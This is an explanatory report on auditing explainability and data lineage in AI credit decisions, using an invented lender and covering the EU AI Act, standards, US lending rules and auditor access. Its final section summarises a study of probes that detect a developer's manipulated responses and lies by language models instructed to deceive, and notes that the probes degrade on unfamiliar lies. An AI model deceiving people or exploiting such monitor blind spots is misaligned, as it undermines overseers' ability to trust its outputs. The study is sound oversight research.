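# Explainability and data lineage in AI audits: what auditors can and cannot verify

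## What an audit of explanations and data lineage checks

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, against stated requirements. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) quotes a recent MIT Press book's definition of an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to the system. When a system helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit, the audit often has to cover explainability and data lineage. Explainability is the extent to which someone can give a person the reasons for a model's output. The model is the part of the system that turns input values into a score or a decision. Data lineage is the record of where data came from, every change made to it, and which models and decisions used it.

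A refused applicant who asks why may be asking which facts about them went into the model, or which past cases developers used to train the model to weigh such facts.

### Criteria, evidence and opinion

Most of the vocabulary for these audits comes from the auditing of management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to run its affairs. In *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process. The auditor obtains evidence and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the organisation fulfils the audit criteria.

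An audit criterion is a requirement worded so that evidence can show whether the organisation meets it. "The model must be explainable" is too vague to be a criterion, because two competent auditors could look at the same model and disagree. A usable criterion is "For any refusal in the past year, the lender can produce the input values and the model version that gave the score." The auditor compares evidence with each criterion and finds either conformity or nonconformity. Together, the findings support an overall conclusion, which financial auditors call an opinion.

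*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) notes that auditing standards rank inquiry, meaning asking people, as a weak form of evidence that auditors should combine with inspecting records or redoing the work. An engineer's statement that the team removed duplicate loans before training mainly helps the auditor decide where to look. Auditors also have limited time. ISO notes that they generally work from samples, so the confidence they can place in a conclusion depends on how they chose those samples.

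*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of the leading AI companies, asks that every report include its scope, its level of assurance (how confident the auditor is in the opinion), its conclusions and the reasoning behind them. Readers need this information to use the opinion. The proposal also asks that auditors be able to set their own criteria instead of validating ones the company picked.

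### Who performs audits

Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine and can often see source code and training data that outsiders cannot. However, *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible and independent, and rarely learn the results.

ISO/IEC (2025) sets requirements meant to support the competence, consistency and reliability of the third-party bodies that certify AI management systems. Such a certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular refusal was correct or whether anyone can explain it.

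Regulators carry out or require audits under statute. In the European Union, member states designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess certain high-risk systems before they reach the market. Independent researchers and journalists often audit systems without the company's cooperation. In the best-known case, the newsroom ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a system that US courts used to predict reoffending. Verma and colleagues cite the investigation for its finding of racial bias against defendants of colour.

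Actual practice is looser than these categories suggest. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on system integration audits, which examine how the components of an AI system work together. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents did not specify an auditor role. The review concluded that these exercises resembled evaluations more than formal audits. Diakopoulos similarly considers "evaluation" the better word when the product team does the examining. He adds that even a strong audit only produces information, which courts, regulators or the public must then use.

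### An invented lender

The worked examples use an invented lender and invented figures. Last year the lender scored 40,000 loan applications with a model it had trained on 200,000 past loans. Of those loans, 120,000 were its own, 60,000 came from data it bought from a credit bureau, and 20,000 came from a smaller lender it had acquired. One refused applicant asks why the lender turned them down.

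This lender's model is tree-based. A decision tree is a series of if-then questions (is income above this figure? has the applicant missed a payment?) that ends in a number. A person can read a single small tree from top to bottom, but this model adds up the numbers from hundreds of trees, and the same input may appear in many of them. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), cites a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once. If that is right, nobody will be able to explain this applicant's score by reading the trees.

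The lender therefore relies on a post-hoc explanation, which is computed by a separate method after the model has produced its output. Here the lender uses feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the score. SHAP and LIME are the best-known examples.

### Explainability and its neighbours

Audit criteria use terms such as "explainability" and "interpretability" that have no settled meanings, and two respected sources nearly swap their definitions. In a BIS paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use explainability for the question "why did the model produce this output?" and interpretability for the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings, or how it arrived at the output. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assigns "how" to explainability and "why" to interpretability. The BIS paper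 acknowledges the conflict in a footnote. A technical specification from ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term for both.

If the lender promises an "explainable" model, an auditor who reads the promise in NIST's sense will ask for a description of the mechanism, and could pass a lender that cannot tell a refused applicant why it refused them. Writing the question the lender must answer into the audit criterion avoids this problem. From here on, this report follows the BIS usage, in which explainability refers to why a model produced a result and interpretability refers to how it did so.

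Explainability is also a matter of degree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a supervisor may not always be able to answer yes or no when assessing whether a model is explainable, and that the answer could be "yes, to a certain extent", with the threshold depending on the context and on what the assessor requires. Explainability also depends on the audience. The applicant may want to know what change would have led to approval, while the auditor needs to know that and much more, including how the model behaves across all 40,000 applications.

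Transparency is broader and in some ways easier to achieve. It means that appropriate information about the system reaches the people concerned. The lender could be fairly transparent by publishing the model's design, accuracy and data sources, and the applicant still wouldn't know why they were refused.

Traceability is the ability to use records to follow how an output was produced. OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* calls for it in relation to datasets, processes and decisions, so that people can analyse outputs and answer inquiries. Guidance from PANELFIT, a European project on technology ethics and law, extends the records to data gathering and labelling. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) also covers how a system's makers created it and for what purpose. These records don't guarantee an explanation. The lender might keep every input value, model version and training file in order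 and still have no one who could explain why those 200,000 loans led to that score.

Suppose instead that the lender had used one small tree, which anyone could read, but had kept no log. Its staff could explain what the tree would do with any application, but an auditor could not establish what it did with this one last March. The lender's problem would be auditability, the capacity of a system to undergo independent evaluation against set standards. Verma and colleagues treat auditability as separate from transparency and explainability, though both contribute to it, and they tie it to documentation, traceable data and access to logs. *Statement 4* of the Australian Government's AI technical standard lists what logging may cover: system inputs and outputs, the system version, and any modification, together with who made it, on what authority and why.

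### Two chains

To trace the refusal, the auditor follows two chains of records. They meet at the model version.

The first chain runs from the decision to its inputs. The auditor uses the application number on the refusal letter to find the log entry, which should hold the input values, the score, the approval cut-off, the time and the model version used. The auditor then traces the input values to their origins, here the application form and the applicant's credit file. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed recording such chains across whole systems, including the later effects of each decision, because accountability had come to depend on many connected systems rather than one algorithm.

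The second chain runs from the model version to its training data. The version should lead to a record of the training run, and that record to the exact file of 200,000 loans. The file leads back to the lender's own database, the bureau's delivery and the acquired lender's old system. People changed the data between those sources and the file by dropping rows, converting currencies and deciding how many months of arrears counted as a default.

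The audit depends on how the chains are linked. Azarang distinguishes a label, which people maintain by convention, from an identifier computed from the content. Such an identifier is usually a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that in practice changes whenever the file does. If the lender's log entries give the model version only as "production", and the lender replaced the production model in June, the label fits two models and the auditor cannot tell which training file to open. Azarang describes a real case from a software pipeline that had approved the release of an AI system. The identity field was empty in all fourteen evidence records, and the only remaining identifier named a slot shared by two different releases. The pipeline's own checks had not flagged the gap.

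Little is known about how often lineage chains break, or where. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation system, observes that earlier literature sets out what should be traceable but not where tracing fails in a large recommender in production. The lender's chain has at least two likely breaking points: the bureau, which is a separate company with its own records, and the acquired lender's systems, which may no longer exist.

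### Three claims about a record

Suppose the auditor finds the log entry, which lists two missed payments in the past year, and the lender says these were the reason for the refusal. The lender is making three claims: that a record of the missed payments exists, that the record is true, and that the missed payments caused the refusal. It is easy to mistake evidence for the first claim for evidence of the third. ISO defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something", which covers the first two claims but has no special word for the third.

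The auditor can settle the first claim for this applicant by opening the log. The same claim is harder to check for the whole log, because no sample of entries can reveal the ones that were never written. To check that nothing is missing, the auditor needs a count from another source, such as the number of decision letters the lender sent.

To check whether the record is true, the auditor must compare it with something outside it, and there are two claims to check. The first is that the model received the value "two". The auditor can test this by replay, running the recorded inputs through the recorded model version and comparing the scores. A different score shows that something in the record is wrong or missing. A matching score is good evidence but not proof, because a false value would give the same score if the model's trees ignored the difference. The second claim is that the applicant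 missed two payments. If the bureau mixed up two people with the same name, the log could record the model's input accurately and still be wrong about the applicant. Replay can't detect that error, so the auditor needs the applicant's bank records or information from the original creditor.

A record can also be only partly true. Azarang reports a release manifest in which every content hash was correct, but the release name had been wrong for twelve releases in a row. An auditor who checked only the hashes would have missed the wrong name.

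The third claim is about cause, which an accurate record does not establish. The log entry may also correctly give the applicant's years at their current address, even though no tree in the model uses that value. To learn whether the missed payments mattered, the auditor has to change them to zero, leave everything else as it was, and run the model again. If the score now clears the cut-off, the missed payments made the difference for this application. If it does not, they may still have counted. The missed payments and the applicant's debts might each have been enough for a refusal, in which case removing only one would not change the decision.

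An ISO/IEC specification counts both rationales and justifications as explanations. A rationale identifies causes that did affect the system's decision. A justification gives information sufficient for choosing that decision, without assuming anything about what affected it. For example, any loan officer might accept two missed payments as grounds for refusal, even if the model's score depended almost entirely on debt. The specification also accepts that an explanation for an end user can favour ease of understanding over faithfulness, which is how well the explanation agrees with what determined the output. That may be reasonable in a letter to a customer, but an auditor would be mistaken to treat the letter as evidence of what caused the decision.

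The same three claims arise for training data, where the third takes far more work to test. An inventory that lists 20,000 loans from the acquired lender shows that a record exists. To establish whether the training run read those loans unaltered, an auditor has to examine the file and the run. Whether the loans affected this refusal is a separate question, and NIST likewise distinguishes between keeping the provenance of training data and attributing decisions to subsets of it. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the 20,000 loans and score the applicant again, allowing for any randomness in training. The lender's share of the file can't replace that test. It supplied a tenth of the rows, but its loans may have had no effect on this applicant's result, or a large one if it was the only one of the three sources with many similar borrowers.

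## Laws and standards that set the requirements

An auditor can take criteria for the lender from laws, supervisors' guidance or technical standards. Most of these texts require some form of explanation or lineage, but very few specify a test and almost none sets a pass mark. The auditor has to establish what a text requires and whether it binds this lender yet, and then define any missing test or pass mark.

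### Data, documents and logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, and its most detailed duties fall on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, who uses it. The invented lender built its own model, so if it lends in the EU, it is both provider and deployer.

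Article 10 requires data governance practices for training data that suit the system's purpose. The amended wording, which RGPD's *Article 10 Data and data governance* reproduces, says those practices must cover "data collection processes and the origin of data". The article also covers preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning, and it requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of these requirements. Auditors might therefore disagree about whether the lender meets the article if it can name the acquired company as the origin of 20,000 loans but can't show how its staff converted them.

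Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation, and Annex IV lists the contents. On lineage, the list includes the provenance of the training data and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them. On explanation, it includes the system's general logic and main design choices. These items describe the system as a whole, so a complete file could contain nothing about any one applicant. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps" use a simplified form for this documentation, which notified bodies must accept.

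The Omnibus also requires one gap in data lineage. A new Article 4a lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias when no other data will do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If the lender used such data to correct its model, an auditor who arrives a year later can read why the processing was necessary but can't repeat the correction.

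The European Commission's *Article 12* says high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, says these logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The listed purposes do not include tracing an individual decision. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* adds that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

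Article 12 lists the minimum that logs must contain for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, and that list includes the input data behind each match. It has no such list for credit, so a lender that logged error rates and model changes but not applicants' input values could argue that it complied. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so unless another law required longer, the lender could lawfully delete the entry for a March refusal by October.

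Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but it gives no way to measure whether a system is transparent enough. The system's instructions must also describe, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. In the lender's case, these would be instructions to its own credit staff.

The lender would assess its own credit model against these articles, and no outside body has to check the model before it enters use. According to the Omnibus's recitals, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that notified bodies assess. An independent auditor may therefore be the first outsider to examine the credit model.

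### When the duties start

In December 2026, Articles 10 to 13 of the AI Act do not yet apply to any credit model. The European Parliament and Council moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the change to 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline. An auditor can still use the articles as criteria today, but should call the result a readiness check because they do not yet bind the lender.

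The duties may never apply to the lender's model. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the December 2027 start date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The lender's model was already scoring applications last year, so if the lender leaves the design alone, it could keep using the model without meeting Articles 10 to 13.

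The amending text gives no threshold for a significant change, so it is unclear what counts. Adding a new data source and new inputs probably would, but retraining the same design on another year of loans might not, even though it could change who gets credit. The auditor needs the model's version history to find out whether the law applies, so a lender with poor lineage records may be unable to prove that it is exempt.

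### The applicant's right to an explanation

Unlike Articles 10 to 13, Article 86 gives the refused applicant a right to invoke directly. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86* entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused loan could qualify. The article doesn't define "clear", "meaningful" or "main elements", and it doesn't mention training data.

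It is doubtful whether the right already exists in practice. Article 86 is not among the postponed parts of the Act, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. On a plain reading, applicants have had the right since then. However, Article 6, which makes Annex III systems "high-risk", was postponed by Parliament and Council. The exemption for older systems also covers "this Regulation", not just the postponed parts, and every system in use today predates December 2027. The exemption seems the stronger objection. Until a court or the Commission settles this, an auditor would be unwise to report a breach of Article 86 as a clear nonconformity. Some authorities are preparing businesses for requests anyway. The Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business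 manual* (2025), written for Austria's social affairs ministry, includes a chapter on how to respond.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted those words in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check, and she asked how the check had worked. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different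 data about her would have led to a different result.

An auditor can test that suggestion. If the lender tells the applicant that one missed payment instead of two would have led to approval, the auditor can rerun the model with one missed payment. The word "actually" also rules out a letter that gives a reasonable justification that played no part in the score.

The Court also ruled that a company that considers the requested information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general rule denying access to trade secrets. The lender therefore can't refuse an applicant's request simply by calling the model a secret. The ruling gives no access rights to private auditors, who have to obtain them by contract.

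Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The GDPR therefore takes precedence when the lender's model alone refused the loan. If a loan officer made the final decision and actually weighed the score against other facts, the GDPR right may not apply, and Article 86 would apply instead. The auditor needs to know which happened, and the only evidence may be in the lending department's workflow records.

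### European standards that support the Act

The Act leaves much of its detail to harmonised standards. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a company follows a standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's guidance on these standards, the burden is then on the authorities to disprove conformity.

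Only one such standard exists so far for high-risk systems, EN 18286 on quality management. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the other standards were still in development in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that wrote EN 18286, say in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it sets requirements for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October.

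EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have procedures for managing data and keeping records, among other things. The presumption of conformity covers only that article. A lender that follows EN 18286 will have good evidence of a working quality system by December 2027, but no presumption that its training data meet Article 10 or that its logs meet Article 12.

The draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, is more relevant to lineage. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability for the purposes of Article 12. The logs must allow a provider or authority to reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a narrower aim than tracing a refusal. Logs might show that the right model version ran throughout March and scored only consumer loans,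 without preserving what the model received about any one applicant.

The provider also decides how much traceability is appropriate, using a table based on how serious the possible harm is. If the harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The lender would first have to decide whether a wrongful refusal is irreversible, and a family that lost a house purchase because of one might disagree with its decision.

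The draft's definition of an "event" includes an expected change that does not occur, which would help an auditor a great deal. It is rare for missing records to be treated as seriously as wrong ones. If the lender's system should write a log entry for each application and doesn't, that failure is itself an event and may belong in the log.

prEN 18229-1 entered its public enquiry stage on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027, and it carries a warning that it may change and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard. It builds on an international document, ISO/IEC 24970. As Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains, the international standard supplies the technical specification for logging, and the European one connects it to the Act. A third draft, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of datasets and should do for Article 10 what prEN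 18229-1 does for Article 12. Until it is final, the words "sufficiently representative" have no agreed test behind them.

### International standards and certificates

Outside the EU's system, organisations can choose from several voluntary documents. The table shows the main ones.

| Document | On explanation | On lineage | For whom, and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Aims and methods for explaining AI systems | Not its subject | Any organisation; published 2025 |
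| ISO/IEC 24970 | Not its subject | Logging by AI systems | Any organisation; reached final draft by June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Not its subject | Measures of data quality and processes for managing it | Organisations that use data for analytics or machine learning; main parts published 2024–2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Information for users | A process for recording data provenance; event logs while the system is in use | Organisations that want a certificate; published 2023 |
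| ISO/IEC 42006 | None of its own | None of its own | Bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001; published 2025 |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | A documented and explained model as a desired outcome | Provenance of training data | Any organisation; published 2023 |
| Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix | Controls on explainability | Controls on data provenance | Cloud and AI companies and their assessors; published 2025 |

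None of these documents sets a general pass mark for an explanation or a lineage record. The ISO/IEC 5259 series comes closest, because it defines measures that an auditor can compute, such as the share of rows that contain a required value. If 194,000 of the lender's 200,000 loans have an income figure, the result is 97%. The lender decides whether that is good enough. The measure also doesn't count loans that never reached the file. If somebody forgot to copy 5,000 defaulted loans from the acquired lender's system, the remaining rows could still score 100%.

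The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, publishes auditing guidelines that suggest what an assessor should examine under each of its controls. For an auditor starting from nothing, these are more practical than NIST's framework, which describes outcomes but does not specify the evidence. The guidelines still depend on the organisation's own idea of an adequate explanation.

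ISO/IEC 42001 needs more care than the others because people may think its certificate proves more than it does. The standard's provenance control requires the organisation to define and document a process for recording where its data came from. A certification auditor will look for the written process, ask staff how they use it and check some examples. Suppose the lender followed its process for the bureau's 60,000 loans and its own 120,000, but imported the acquired lender's 20,000 without recording where they came from. The auditor could sample the bureau's data, find good records and recommend certification. That would be a reasonable conclusion about the management system, but it would not help an applicant whose refusal depended on the acquired lender's loans.

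A management system can work well even when some outputs are wrong, and its purpose is partly to find and correct such errors. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, does not make certification a test of the AI system's decisions. An organisation may also leave out controls it considers unnecessary if it justifies the choice, so the auditor should ask for the document that lists which controls apply.

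A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the AI Act's quality management duty. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions inconsistent with the Act's requirements, so it requested a separate European standard, EN 18286. A lender that holds the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has useful groundwork for EN 18286, but the certificate gives it no legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

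### Rules for particular sectors

Some sector rules come much closer to a criterion auditors can use. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give refused applicants a right to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet internal standards. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out any principal reason. It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

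The commentary also describes how a lender may choose the reasons. It can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Or it can compare the applicant with the average for all applicants. Other methods may be acceptable too. The choice can change the answer. Say the refused applicant received 10 points for payment history and 15 for debt:

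| Factor | Applicant | Average near the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 30 | 20 | 22 | 12 |
| Debt | 15 | 25 | 10 | 32 | 17 |

The first method puts payment history at the top of the letter, and the second puts debt there. Both methods are allowed, so an auditor who checks the letter must know which one the lender adopted, and should be suspicious if it changed from one applicant to the next. The commentary's methods suit a scorecard that awards points for each factor, but this lender's model consists of hundreds of trees that share inputs and do not produce such points. The lender has to use a feature attribution to create them, so the letter can be no more accurate than the attribution.

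US law also supports some data lineage. Lenders must keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. If they relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires them to name the bureau that supplied it and to tell the applicant about the right to dispute errors. The applicant can then check whether the two missed payments happened. These rules do not require the lender to trace the refusal to the loans that trained the model.

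Bank supervisors focus on model risk, the losses and bad decisions that come from faulty or misused models. From 2011 the main US guidance was the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7, under which a bank's documentation should let people unfamiliar with a model understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. SR 26-2 replaced it in 2026 and excludes generative and agentic AI. If the lender is a bank supervised by the Federal Reserve, the new guidance can cover its tree-based model but would not cover a language model that drafts the refusal letters. Supervisory guidance does not have the force of law, and examiners use it to judge a bank's controls rather than the reasons in a letter.

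Canada's equivalent is Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions and expressly covers AI models. It takes effect on 1 May 2027, so in December 2026 institutions are still preparing for it. Institutions should understand and document the lineage and provenance of the data their models use, and should match the depth of their controls, including explainability, to each model's risk. Because institutions rate that risk themselves, an auditor would need to test the rating first. A lender that had rated its credit model as low-risk could comply with weak controls.

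The most specific text on explanation methods is Annex 22, a proposed addition to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which bind companies that make medicines. The draft, which the Commission released for consultation in July 2025, applies to models whose behaviour is fixed after training and rules out generative AI for critical tasks. During testing, the manufacturer should record which features of the test data contributed to a decision, such as the rejection of a batch. The draft lists SHAP, LIME and heat maps, which mark the important parts of an image, as suitable techniques. As part of approving the test results, someone must then review the features to check whether the model relied on appropriate evidence.

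The review is a good idea because it might reveal, for example, that a model that inspects vials has learned to reject those photographed under a certain lamp, if the heat map centres on the reflection. But the draft sets no minimum number of cases to review and no rule for when a feature is inappropriate, and the review would work only as well as the attribution methods the draft names. The draft does set a threshold for the model's performance, which should be at least as good as that of the process it replaces, but it sets no comparable threshold for the explanation.

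### Turning one duty into three criteria

Suppose the lender's board has adopted a policy that reads, "Credit decisions must be explainable and traceable to the data behind them." It is a fair summary of what many of these laws and standards aim at, and an auditor can't test it. It does not identify which decisions or which data it covers, who must be able to do the explaining, or what would count as failure. The auditor could propose these criteria in its place:

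1. For any refusal letter sent in the past year, the lender can use the application number to produce the input values, the score, the cut-off and the hash of the model version. Running that version on those values gives the recorded score to two decimal places.
2. For every model version used in the past year, the lender can produce the training file whose hash appears in the record of the training run. It can assign each row to one of the three sources and account for every step that added, removed or changed rows.
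3. Each reason in a refusal letter names an input that lowered the score. When the auditor replaces that input with the average for applicants just above the cut-off and changes nothing else, the score rises by at least five points. No input missing from the letter produces a larger rise than one that the letter names.

The first criterion goes beyond Article 12, which may not require a log entry for each applicant, and is closer to the US duty to keep the information behind a credit decision. The second makes "the origin of data" in Article 10 testable. If the lender can trace the origin of only 185,000 of the 200,000 rows, it has not met the criterion, however good its written process is. The third combines the US rule against omitting a principal reason with the EU Court's requirement that a company explain what it actually did.

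No law specifies five points, and a lender whose scores run from 0 to 1,000 might reasonably argue for 20. The comparison with applicants just above the cut-off is also a choice, as the two US methods show. The lender and the auditor need to fix the numbers and the comparison before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise, the lender can pick a threshold that its letters pass.

A criterion for individual refusals also needs a sampling rule. The auditor can't replay every refusal by hand, so the parties might agree that the first criterion is met if a random sample contains no failures. If 1% of all refusals would fail, the chance of drawing *n* refusals without finding a failure is about 0.99 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% at *n* = 299. A sample of 299 with no failures would give the auditor about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of refusals fail. The auditor should draw the sample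 from the letters, because the log may lack entries.

The third criterion will sometimes give the wrong answer. If missed payments and debt were each enough to hold an applicant's score down, an accurate letter that named both could fail. The auditor could allow for this by changing pairs of inputs when a single change has little effect. That makes the test slower and requires the auditor to run the lender's model many times, which a lender that has agreed only to hand over documents may refuse.

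## Agreeing the auditor's access and the level of assurance

The lender's auditor now has three criteria but no right to inspect anything. Private auditors get access by contract, so before work starts the auditor and the lender have to agree on what the auditor will see and how confident a conclusion that access can support.

### What to ask for

Black-box access lets the auditor see only inputs and outputs. White-box access also includes the model's parameters, or weights (the numbers it learned in training), and its activations (the intermediate values it computes to produce an output). Diakopoulos also describes "outside-the-box" access to the rest of the system, including the training data. He treats black-box access as the minimum and thinks any further access should depend on the scope of the audit.

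| What the auditor asks for | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Queries with inputs the auditor chooses | Would the decision change if one fact about the applicant changed? |
| Raw scores as well as approvals and refusals | How close was the applicant to the cut-off, and how far did each change move the score? |
| Internal activations | Does the output the company reported fit what happened inside the model? |
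| Weights | Does the auditor get the same score without relying on the company to run the model? |
| Training data | Which past loans did the model learn from, and where did they come from? |
| Logs | Which inputs and model version lay behind a past refusal? |
| Staff interviews | Why did people make choices that no document explains, and where should the auditor look next? |
| Computing time | How many cases can the auditor test, and can the auditor retrain the model? |

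In the lender's model, the trees take the place of weights, and the nearest equivalent to activations is the branch that an applicant followed in each tree. The trees fit in one file, so white-box access would be easy to arrange if the lender agreed.

Computing time is easy to forget when agreeing the auditor's access. If the model has 20 inputs, changing each of them once for 299 sampled refusals takes 5,980 runs, and changing every pair takes another 56,810. An ordinary computer could do all of these runs in minutes. Retraining the model without the acquired lender's 20,000 loans is a much bigger request. The auditor needs the training code and data as well as the machine, and has to repeat the retraining several times to allow for randomness in training.

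The lender can't grant access to everything. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a model's transparency depends partly on whether a firm built it in-house or bought a proprietary one. If the lender's model uses the bureau's credit score as an input, the auditor can see the score but would need the bureau's consent to learn how the bureau calculates it.

### How much access an audit needs

Auditors tend to ask for more access than companies want to give, and until recently neither side had much evidence about how much a particular audit needs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor may see and produces the auditor's answer. They varied how far into the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it had, and how many parameters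 it had, a stand-in for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds and compared the probe's answers with the known correct answers. Where two combinations did equally well, an auditor could in principle accept less of one resource for more of another.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes, with gaps of different sizes. Increasing the probe's queries from 4 to 100 cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Using a larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while adding access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

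This makes sense because a fairness gap is measured from a model's outputs. Suppose the lender approves about half the applicants in each of two groups. With 50 applicants from each group, the standard error of the measured gap is about √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, or ten percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, it is one point. An auditor who has only a few dozen decisions would gain more from asking for additional decisions than from asking for the model's trees.

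The results were very different when the probe had to detect a dishonest developer. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a similar input in the opposite class. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries or parameters it had. On average, seeing the raw score added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe saw more than the prediction.

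The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using an existing dataset in which the models were instructed to deceive. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts could make up for some of the missing access, but on average not all of it. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. For Mistral's model, however, extra transcripts could fully make up for the missing layers. A contract that suits one model may therefore give an auditor too little access to another.

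The probes also scored much lower on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For some kinds of lie, more access lowered the scores, possibly because the probes had learned details specific to their training examples.

The fairness result suggests that if the lender won't hand over its trees, it could instead offer the auditor unlimited queries with raw scores. That would be enough to measure approval gaps and test the reasons in refusal letters. The auditor would still have to trust the lender to answer honestly and to use the model that scored real applicants.

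I would not carry the numbers over to a real audit, though.

The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny neural networks with five inputs and synthetic data, whereas the lender's model is larger and isn't a neural network. Goyal and colleagues could also train their probes on many models whose true answers they knew, which a working auditor can't do. Their trade-off charts show the best of the 64 runs, so an auditor with one attempt should expect a somewhat lower score. But a better method might achieve more with the same access, so a low score doesn't prove that the access was too limited. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data, weights, documents or logs, which matter most for data lineage.

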